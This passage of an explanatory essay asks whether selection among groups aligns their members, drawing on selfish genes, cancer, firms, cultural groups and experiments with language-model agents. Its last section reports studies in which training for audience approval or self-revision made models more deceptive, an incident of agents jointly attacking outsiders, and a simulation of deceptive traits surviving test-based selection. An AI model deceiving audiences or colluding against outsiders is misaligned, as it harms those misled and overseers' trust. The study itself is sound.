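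The female's own genes may also affect how often the t is passed on. In the laboratory crosses, the t reached only 79% of offspring when the mother was also a carrier, and 90% when she was not. The lower rate increased litter size by about 8%. Mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress the bias would spread for similar reasons, and *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* explains how they can then favour stronger drivers. The t now has at least four separate driving genes, as one would expect from such an arms race.

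Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, found that mice carrying the t were more likely than other mice to leave their home population. Moving to places where females have fewer mates could reduce the competition carriers' sperm face from other males' sperm. But carriers were no more likely to leave crowded populations than sparse ones, so this explanation remains uncertain.

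### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament. A gene that benefits itself at the animal's expense also harms nearly all the other genes, and a mutation in any of them that stops it can spread. The t block makes up little more than 1% of a mouse's DNA. Most of the other 99% gains nothing from the t's biased inheritance and loses when embryos die, so a mutation that suppresses the t could be favored almost anywhere in the genome. This doesn't require coordination among genes, because each suppressor spreads by its own advantage.

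Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this comparison into mathematical models. They found that the more a selfish gene harms the individual, the more likely other genes are to suppress it, and the faster suppression spreads. Selection also tends to make selfish genes more harmful, because those that bias inheritance more strongly leave more copies, and this makes them more likely to be suppressed. In the models, the majority of genes usually won, regardless of genome size or mutation rate.

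There is some direct evidence that suppressors can stop selfish genes from spreading. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) studied a selfish genetic element in fruit flies that kills rival sperm. They surveyed 90 strains descended from a natural population and concluded that widespread suppressors had stopped it from taking over. *The impact of local population genetic background* reports that in experiments with flour beetles, a natural suppressor could sometimes eliminate a selfish gene if the suppressor was common at the start.

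Suppression can also hide conflict within a genome. As *Selfish genetic elements* explains, crosses between populations sometimes produce offspring that inherit a selfish gene without the matching suppressor, and the gene's harmful effects reappear. Conflict in a team of AI agents could similarly stay hidden until the developer replaced a few members with agents from another team.

The parliament of genes doesn't always suppress selfish genes, however. *Ancient gene drives* notes that some drivers seem to have persisted at stable levels for hundreds of thousands of years, although biologists expect them either to take over completely or to disappear. The t haplotype may be 1.5 to 2 million years old. Drivers may persist because a suppressor helps only when the driver is present, so selection for the suppressor weakens as the driver becomes rare. Scott and West's results also imply that selfish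 genes that do little harm can escape suppression. These genes may be hard to find, especially if they have already spread to every member of a species.

The argument also depends on the genes sharing a body and having mostly equal chances of being passed on. A suppressor on another chromosome spreads because it tends to leave more copies when the mouse has more surviving young. If most genes could spread to other animals on their own, most might not benefit from protecting the mouse. The parliament of genes is strong evidence that selection can build policing among unrelated parts, but these parts already depended on the same whole.

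### Cancer as a loss of signals

The biologist Michael Levin, of Tufts University, explains cancer differently. In his view, cells form a body because signals connect them, and cancer begins when some cells lose those signals and return to behaving like single-celled organisms. His account focuses on a cell's communication with the rest of the body rather than on the mutations inside it.

His laboratory concentrates on electrical signals. A cell normally has a negative voltage across its outer membrane, and this voltage tends to be less negative in cancer cells than in healthy ones. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives −60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and −13 for breast cancer cells taken from patients. This difference could be a side effect of cancer, so the laboratory tested the effect of changing the voltage.

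In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) gave frog tadpoles human cancer genes, which produced tumour-like growths. Fewer growths appeared when they used ion channels, proteins that let charged particles cross the cell membrane, to make distant cells more negative inside. In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, the laboratory later controlled the voltage with light and made some existing growths disappear.

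These experiments are much better evidence of causation than the breast-cell comparison. They show that signals from the rest of the body can help determine whether cells with a cancer gene form a growth. But they don't show that cancer begins when cells lose these signals, because the researchers used cancer genes to start the growths. Tadpole growths may also differ from human tumours that develop over decades.

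Another experiment poses a problem for the simplest version of Levin's account. Cells exchange electrical and chemical signals through channels called gap junctions. If cancer begins when cells become cut off from the body, blocking these channels should cause more tumours. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) found that it caused fewer, whether they blocked the channels inside the tumours, in distant tissue or between the two. Blocking them in distant tissue had the largest effect. Gap junctions might carry both signals that encourage tumours and signals that restrain them, but then the account can't predict the effect of blocking the channels unless it specifies which signals matter.

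The two accounts conflict only in their strongest forms. *A computational model of organism development and carcinogenesis* adopts the view that cancer can result from a breakdown in tissue organisation, with mutations as a consequence rather than the cause. This is hard to reconcile with the findings from skin and oesophagus, where protein-changing mutations are much more common than expected from the number of silent ones. If mutations were only a by-product of disorder, there should be no such excess. The excess shows that some mutations helped cells spread.

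*Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* takes the more moderate position that voltage changes result from cancer genes and sometimes also cause malignant behaviour. This fits well with selection among cells, because a mutation can give a cell an advantage whose size depends on signals from its neighbours. The *TP53* clones that stop growing in human skin may be an example, although nobody knows exactly what restrains them. Selection on whole animals could have produced the neighbours' signals in the same way as other defences.

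A stronger test of Levin's account would be to change only the signals in cells without driver mutations and see whether a tumour forms. If one formed and then disappeared when the original signals were restored, selection among mutant cells could not explain it.

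## Competition between firms and between human groups

Unlike a cell, which nearly always dies if it leaves the body, an employee can leave a firm and start another job the next week. Firms therefore rely largely on wages, contracts and managers to hold together parts that could do well elsewhere. Firms also compete, and those that lose money for long enough disappear. Competition between firms and competition between tribes with different customs are obvious places to look for evidence on whether selection on wholes aligns the parts of human organisations.

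### How markets select firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market can favour profitable conduct even if nobody in it knows what is profitable. Suppose 100 bakers choose their streets by drawing lots. A few years later, most of the surviving bakeries will be on busy streets, and an economist could predict this without knowing the bakers' reasons. A firm survives by making a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. A baker on a fairly busy street, for example, stays in business as long as her sales cover her costs.

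Firms don't leave everything to luck, and Alchian added imitation and trial and error to his account. *From Firms to Computation* compares a firm's routines (its established ways of doing things) to genes, but notes that knowledge also passes between organisations. A bakery can copy a rival's opening hours within a week, so a profitable routine can spread without any firm closing. Managers can also plan ahead, merge two firms, or rewrite the rules for their employees. These processes make firms adapt faster than animals, but they also make it harder to attribute the result to selection. Employees may cooperate, for example, because a manager designed a bonus scheme to encourage it.

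The economist Sidney Winter objected that selection needs firms to repeat and copy what worked, which is difficult if nobody knows what it was. If a bakery succeeds because it is on a busy street, but the owner credits her rye bread, she may well open her second shop on a quiet street. Winter also pointed out that weak competition produces only weak selection.

Economists care about this argument partly because of an assumption they often make. Lawrence Blume and David Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that most economic models assume firms maximise profit with full knowledge of technology and prices. Selection might justify that assumption even if no real manager fits it. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, profit-maximising firms took over when firms could grow only by reinvesting their own profits, but the economy still did not always become efficient. When firms could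 also grow by attracting investors, the profit-maximisers sometimes failed to take over.

Mark Schaffer added another condition in 1989. If only a few firms compete, a firm can get ahead by harming its rivals, even at some loss to itself. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs $10 to make, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they make. If each makes 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. But if one of them makes 40 units, the price falls to $30, and it earns $800 while its rival earns $600. Its own profit has fallen by $100 and its rival's by $300. If the less profitable firm then closes, the firm that did not maximise its profit survives.

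Customers gain from the lower price in this example, but the firm could get the same advantage by sabotaging its rival's factory. The advantage from harming a rival shrinks in a market with hundreds of firms, because one firm then has little effect on the others. A developer who runs two teams of AI agents against each other and keeps the better one would give each team the same incentive to harm the other.

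### A cost that somebody else pays

An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. Suppose two firms dye cloth beside a river. One cleans its waste water, which adds $10 to the cost of each roll, and the other pours the waste into the river, where it does $30 of damage per roll to people downstream.

| Per roll of cloth | Clean firm | Polluting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | $90 | $80 |
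| Cost to people downstream | $0 | $30 |
| Total cost | $90 | $110 |
| Profit if cloth sells for $100 | $10 | $20 |
| Profit if cloth sells for $85 | −$5 | $5 |

If the firms start at the same size and reinvest all their profits in making more cloth, the clean firm grows by 11% a year and the polluting firm by 25%. At a steady price of $100, the polluter makes 76% of the cloth after ten years and 91% after twenty. If the growing supply pushes the price down to $85, the clean firm loses money on every roll and closes. Customers then pay $15 less per roll, but people downstream lose $30 per roll.

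The clean firm would lose even if the employees of both firms cooperated perfectly, and stronger competition between the firms would only remove it sooner. A charge of $30 a roll for polluting would reverse the outcome by raising the polluter's costs to $110. Market selection would be just as strong, but it would favour the firm that does less damage.

Ronn, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, makes the stronger claim that when resources are limited, pursuing one goal while being indifferent to another means working against the second. His example is a company that sells a useful sponge and measures its success by profit, and so neglects its employees, its customers' safety and the environment. The claim is too strong, because a firm that burns less fuel to save money also pollutes less, whether or not it cares about pollution. Ronn also accepts that the pursuit of profit has lifted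 billions of people out of poverty. Selection for profit works against outsiders when protecting them is expensive and they can't make the firm pay for the harm.

### Competition and trust

Competition between firms may encourage cooperation within them. In *The origins of human prosociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) used four kinds of evidence to test whether people trust others more when their firms face more competition. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful.

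| People studied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 614 US workers in 2004 | Industries dominated to different degrees by their 50 largest firms | Trust was 1.9 points higher for each 10 points of sales made by smaller firms |
| Residents of US states | Before and after states admitted banks from other states | The share who trusted others rose by 1.6 points a year |
| 6,447 German workers, 2003 to 2013 | Workers who moved to more or less competitive industries | Trust rose most among those whose new industry was much more competitive |
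| Volunteers in Paris | Pairs playing a game with or without a rival pair | 67% trusted others with a rival pair, and 51% without |

The first comparison is the weakest, because trusting people may prefer certain industries. The banking reforms help with this problem. States admitted outside banks at different times, and credit then became easier to get, so more firms opened and more closed. Trust had not been rising before the reform, and it began to rise about four years afterward. But a rise of 1.6 points a year would add up to 16 points in a decade, which is a lot for a banking reform to achieve, and easier credit could affect people's lives in other ways. Francois and colleagues acknowledge that statewide changes can't show that competition at work caused the rise in trust.

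The German survey followed the same people over time. On average, trust barely changed among those who stayed in their industry or moved between equally competitive industries. Workers who moved to more competitive industries did not earn more, and a rise in trust did not predict such a move. These findings make it less likely that higher pay or an earlier change in attitude explains the result.

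In the Paris experiment, each player had 10 euros per round and could put any amount into a pool shared with a partner. The experimenters increased the pool by half and divided it equally, so a player got back 75 cents for each euro contributed. Players changed partners every round for 19 rounds. The typical contribution started at about 2 euros and fell below 1 euro.

Other players faced a rival pair, and a pair received its pool only if it contributed at least as much as its rivals. The typical contribution quickly rose to more than 6 euros and stayed there until the last round. Generous partners increased a player's winnings and generous rivals reduced them, but both had the same effect on trust. Francois and colleagues conclude that players were learning how cooperative people are, rather than just feeling grateful for the money.

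The rival pair also made contributing in a player's own financial interest, provided that she expected others to contribute. If everyone else contributed 10 euros, a player who did the same would end up with 15. A player who contributed nothing would end up with 17.50 in the ordinary game, but with a rival pair she would lose her share of the pool and keep only her original 10.

These results are reasonably good evidence that competition between groups can make their members more trusting, and the experiment shows that it can make them more cooperative. They are much weaker evidence about selection, because nobody removed the less cooperative pairs in Paris or copied the better ones, and the German study followed workers who changed jobs, not firms that grew or failed. People changed their minds and their behaviour in response to their surroundings. Wilson's Monopoly players would also change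 their behaviour as soon as they heard that the trophy was for teams, before any team had lost.

Competition among individuals can have the opposite effect. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014), acquaintances played an investment game in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. Players were less trustworthy when they competed with members of their own group than when they competed with other groups or not at all. Bauernschuster, Falck and Große (2010) found that recipients also became less trustworthy when investors had to compete with one another, and suggest that recipients then saw an investment as a bid rather than a kindness. A firm in a fiercely competitive industry could therefore still damage cooperation by ranking its employees against each other.

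### Competition and false passes

In New York State, private garages check whether cars meet pollution rules. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who will breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver chooses. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each station and controlled for the area and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this cut the number of failures by slightly more than 1%.

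The researchers did not observe cheating directly but inferred it from where the effect appeared. It was absent at 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets and had no customers to lose. It was also absent for cars from 2001 or later, whose tests are harder to fake, but for older cars each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, which gave stations a reason to be lenient. New stations were most at risk, since 40% of them stopped testing within a year, and their pass rates rose about four times as much with each rival as those of established stations.

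*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) reports much larger effects in Chile, where about half of the local markets have only one car-testing firm. The government decides when new firms may enter, and it deliberately increased the number of firms in 13 markets. Using 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, the study followed the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived. Pass rates at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Pass rates on the pollution test alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so firms failed about half as many cars on that test as before. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20%.

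The effect was largest when a firm lost its monopoly, and adding more competitors increased it little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had a choice of stations. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect, despite clear signs of cheating.

Chilean firms became more lenient about safety faults too, but the researchers found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers notice dangerous faults and either repair them later or drive more carefully. This contrast fits the idea of an externality well, because a driver with bad brakes is in danger himself, while his exhaust mostly harms other people. (Accidents have many other causes, though, so a small increase would be hard to detect.)

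The trust that Francois and colleagues found and the cheating that Bennett and colleagues found could both occur in a single garage. Its mechanics may trust one another, share tools and stay late to help, partly because they all depend on the garage keeping its customers. For the same reason, they may all pass cars that should fail. According to research that Bennett and colleagues cite, inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rates of their new stations, so learning from colleagues can spread cheating as well as trust. The two results don't contradict each other, but this explanation is an inference, because neither study measured both trust and cheating in the same firms.

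Competition often benefits people outside the firm. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* describes experiments in which competition made sellers more trustworthy, especially when buyers had feedback about them. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* reviews evidence that people in small-scale societies with more market exchange tend to behave more generously in experiments. But profit tracks benefit to the people whose choices affect it, such as buyers who can leave a seller that cheats them. People who breathe car exhaust can't take their business away from the garage.

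Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single testing firm, chosen by competitive bidding. They calculate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be under this system. Enforcement in Chile is already intensive, and they doubt that the government could credibly threaten a harsher penalty than taking away a firm's licence. Ending competition for drivers may be the best way to align firms with the public in this market.

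### How customs spread between groups

Human groups also compete without markets, and they differ in their customs as well as their genes. Richerson and colleagues (2003) define culture as information that people acquire from others by imitation or teaching. According to the theory of cultural group selection, customs spread when they help the groups that have them do better than other groups. A successful group may defeat or outgrow its neighbours, the neighbours may copy its customs, or people may move to it and adopt its way of life.

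Customs can stay different between groups more easily than genes can. Suppose 90% of one village and 10% of another carry some gene, and a tenth of each village moves to the other every generation. The gap between them falls from 80 points to 64 after one generation and to about 9 after ten. If the villages differ in a custom instead, and newcomers adopt whatever most of their new neighbours do, the gap may not shrink. Selection between groups can then act on lasting differences, which the two-group example lacked.

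Punishment can also remove the conflict between the two levels of selection. Suppose a village maintains an irrigation canal, and a farmer who skips the work saves five days. If most of his neighbours help make shirkers do ten extra days of labour, he will do his share. Enforcing the rule takes effort too, but not much once nearly everybody turns up. If hardly anyone enforces it, he and everyone else will stay at home. Both situations are stable, so competition between villages only has to spread the better one, as in Alexiou and Cooney's model.

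Punishment can preserve almost any custom, including a harmful one. Villagers could, for example, punish anyone who educates a daughter or trades with foreigners. The theory therefore needs both punishment, which explains why groups keep their customs, and competition between groups, which may explain which customs last. *From Firms to Computation* gives rules a similar role in companies. It draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, and treats her principles as ways to change the interactions between people or AI agents so that they cooperate.

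How fast this process works depends on how often groups fail. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) collected records of group extinction in New Guinea in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. From such figures, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

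A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that one in six clans without a useful custom dies out each generation, clans with it never do, and offshoots of surviving clans, with the same customs, fill the gaps. The custom would take 24 generations, or about 600 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. It would take longer if some clans with the custom also died out. Selection of this kind could have shaped societies over thousands of years, but it is too slow to explain a change that takes a few decades. Customs could spread much faster if groups copied successful neighbours, because no group would have to die out.

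Turchin points out that using clans is difficult because when a clan loses a war, most of its members survive and join other clans where they have relatives. Whole cultural groups rarely die out, even though clans often do. If neighbouring clans share most of their customs, replacing one clan with another changes little, and the relevant extinction rate may be far lower than 16.7%.

Carlos Santana and colleagues raise another objection, which is that less successful groups usually copy only some of a successful group's customs, and selection between groups may not explain which ones they copy. A village might copy its rich neighbour's religion but not the canal that made the neighbour rich. A body's offspring, by contrast, inherit nearly all its genes together.

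### Cooperation among people who share customs

Arizona State University's *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) describes a more recent test, by Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew in Kenya. If competition between cultural groups produced human cooperation, people should cooperate most readily with those who share their customs, even strangers. Handley and Mathew recorded the beliefs and willingness to cooperate of 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups when those groups' culture was more like their own.

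The theory predicts this result, but other theories could predict it too. Groups with similar customs may also trade more, intermarry more or have fought each other less, and any of these could make them cooperate. The study sampled many people, but they came from only four peoples, which gives six pairs to compare. Richerson and colleagues, who defend cultural group selection, list reciprocity, kin selection and selection on genes at several levels among the rival explanations of human cooperation. Francois and colleagues note that Richerson and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that there were too few quantitative studies to judge between the explanations with much precision.

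If the theory is right, the cooperation it explains is limited, because a custom can spread by helping a group defeat its neighbours. The Mae Enga of New Guinea lost 18% of their clans per generation, mostly in wars with other clans. Suppose two neighbouring clans each have 100 adult men. One fines men who stay at home during a raid, and 90 turn up. The other has no such rule, and only 50 turn up. The fine reduces defection in the first clan, but it also makes that clan more dangerous to its neighbour. Similarly, a group of AI agents that were well aligned with each other but not with people would be more dangerous to people than a group that cooperated less well.

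Institutions that cover both groups can change this. A court that both clans accept could make raiding unprofitable by fining raiders, just as the first clan fines men who stay at home. The charge on the polluting dye works protects people downstream in the same way, but only if someone can measure the waste and force the firm to pay. The clean firm would benefit from the charge, but the polluter would have good reason to oppose it.

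## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Imitation and planning make selection hard to isolate in firms and clans. AI agents are easier to study because an experimenter can copy an agent exactly, delete it, hide the rules from it and run the same history ten times. The results depend on what the experimenter copies (an agent, a group or a piece of text) and on what counts as success.

### Evolving a motive

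Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. The agents played one of two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water source, which earns them no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick too fast strip the orchard bare.

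Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions. Most also had a reward network, which gave the agent extra reward depending on how well it and the other players were doing. It worked like a motive, since it could reward an agent when others picked apples. The agents learned while they played, and over a longer period selection copied and altered the networks in a population of 50.

| Players in a game | Reward network | How selection scored the reward network | Group's total score |
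|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | Agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Similar in cooperativeness | None | – | No better |
| Similar in cooperativeness | One per agent | Agent's own score | Very high |
| Random | One shared by all five | Group's total score | Very high |

(A score of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.)

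Assortment worked only when the agents had a motive that could evolve. The experimenters also had to rank agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved and group those of similar rank. The shared reward network needed no ranking, and selection on the group's total score seems to have produced cooperation among players grouped at random.

But sharing the network also removed all differences in motive within a group, much as a bottleneck does. A selfish reward network could never exploit a generous one, because the two were never used in the same game. When all five players share a motive, the average player's score is a fifth of the group's, so scoring the network by individual results would probably have favoured the same motives. The sharing therefore probably mattered more than the group score. Wang and colleagues say that this is not a standard case of multilevel selection, because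 policy networks kept switching reward networks.

### A donation game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied agents run by language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each round they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice the amount given. Agents never met the same partner twice, but a donor could see how much its partner had recently given to another agent.

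After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. The experiment ran five times with each model, for ten generations each time.

Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations, which means they gave more. Those running Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and those running GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five runs. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs, where the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation must start above some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

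In another version, agents could punish a partner by spending some of their own resources to destroy some of the partner's. This option made the Claude agents richer, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. The Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

All 12 agents belonged to one group, so there was no selection between groups. Selection within the group might favour defectors, but reputation can reverse this, because donors can refuse to help agents that were stingy to others. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents removed, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

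Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out another explanation, that Claude tends to make a strategy more generous when it rewrites it. Generosity would then rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

### What changes without selection

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

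One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude made a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. A third condition replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so they could not plan around them.

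| Average of ten runs, first to last of 25 rounds | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the second market, an agent that used 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" lasted longer, but they got most of the sums wrong because they did not write out their working. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. Accuracy collapsed because selection removed the written working it depended on, even though nothing in this market rewarded wrong answers.

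Accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. With only ten runs, this rise could be due to chance. If it is real, rewriting alone could explain about half of the improvement in the market that fined wrong answers. This makes the other explanation of the donation game more plausible, at least for models that tend to improve what they rewrite.

This experiment shows that selection can change a trait that nobody scored. It does not test cooperation, because the agents never interacted.

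### Small groups and large ones

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to selection between groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either "collective" or "selfish" (or a similar word). The models then turned their strategies into code, so that hundreds of agents could play without querying the model at every move.

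In the public goods game, the players' contributions are doubled and split equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players take from a stock that grows back if they don't take too much.

The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. They played in random groups of four or 64. Each user then compared results with another random user, and was more likely to adopt the other's model and attitude if the other had earned more. The table shows averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

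| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why small groups did better in the public goods and common pool games. Some groups of four consist entirely of collective users by chance, and other users may copy the high earners in these groups.

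This is weaker evidence for group selection than it seems. Users occasionally changed attitude at random, which by itself would keep the collective share near 50%. Selection therefore reduced the share in two of the games, even in groups of four, and raised it only slightly in the third. Group size also changes the incentives. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64, so defecting is more tempting in the larger group.

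One model, Gemini, also accounts for much of the high welfare in the common pool game. By the end, 84% of users in groups of four had Gemini, and about half of those users had it with the selfish attitude. Gemini's strategies preserved the stock fairly well in groups of four whichever attitude they had.

Results from two-player games are more encouraging. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extended an earlier study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to four newer models. Agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and those with higher payoffs left more copies. The models favoured cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

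The two findings are compatible. In a two-player game, an agent can punish a defector without affecting anyone else, but in an anonymous group of 64, an agent that stops contributing also punishes the cooperators. A developer may therefore learn little about large teams from results on pairs.

Competition between groups can also change behaviour when no group is copied. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents cooperated most when they met repeatedly within their group and their group also competed with others. Neither condition alone reliably sustained cooperation. The agents revised their own plans as they played, so this result, like that of the experiment with rival pairs in Paris, is evidence about responses to competition.

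The environment also affects which groups selection would favour. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared populations of altruistic agents, selfish agents and an even mix of the two. The altruistic population did best when resources were scarce, but the mixed population did best when resources were plentiful. A developer who copied the most successful populations in a rich environment would therefore keep some selfish agents, as in the models where the best groups contain some defectors.

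### Winning an audience

The donation game and the games for larger groups include only players, so they can't show how cooperative agents would treat outsiders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had cooperated in an unauthorised attack that harmed outsiders, although this was an incident and not a selection experiment.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) directly measured an effect on people outside the system. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. A model wrote two messages about the same product, election candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred.

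El and Zou trained the model further on the winning message and the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the losing message. Selection here acted on pieces of text, and the training made the model more likely to write similar text. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

El and Zou then tested the models on new material and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the second method's results for misleading product claims in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

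| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

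One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. Populist language in election messages rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also became more common. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which spread less disinformation after training.

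The size of the increase varied widely. After training, about one more in every 32 of Qwen's social media posts was deceptive, but only about one more in every 300 of Llama's sales pitches was misleading. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the gain in persuasion was not limited to simulated customers. The test did not measure whether the descriptions deceived the participants.

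I think the experiment is good evidence that training for an audience's approval can increase deception, but it doesn't show that deception won the contests. Under the first training method, Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but Qwen won only 50.08% of contests. The main comparison was with untrained models, not with models trained on randomly picked messages, so some of the change might have occurred without selection, as in the donation game.

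The audience had complete control over which message won, but this did not protect it. It saw only the messages and could not check them against the facts, so it could not tell which choice was good for it.

Agents can also learn to deceive by revising themselves. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts rewrote their own instructions after each attempt. Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% when the rules allowed deception, and GPT-5's rose from 6% to 48% when the rules didn't mention it. Both became more deceptive. No agent was copied at another's expense, so competition can encourage deception even without selection in a population.

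### Selecting models by their test results

Developers can select for safety as well as popularity by testing models and building on those that pass. Eicher (2026) simulated what this might do over many generations, without using actual AI models, in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model was a collection of beliefs, and each belief had two numbers: a signal (how good it looked on a test) and a value (how good it was for the world). A deceptive belief had a positive signal and a negative value.

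Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is based on the average signal of those beliefs. The model's chance of being copied is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another leaves about 1.1 times as many copies when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as many when β is 15.

The correlation between signal and value, ρ, measures how good the test is. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

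1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when the test reveals nothing about value (ρ = 0), 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect (ρ = 1). Selection removes beliefs that look bad and keeps those that look good, whatever their value. At ρ = 0, the deceptive share therefore rose from 25% to about 35%. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but barely changed the final share, which stayed between 19% and 21% when Eicher varied only the selection strength, β.

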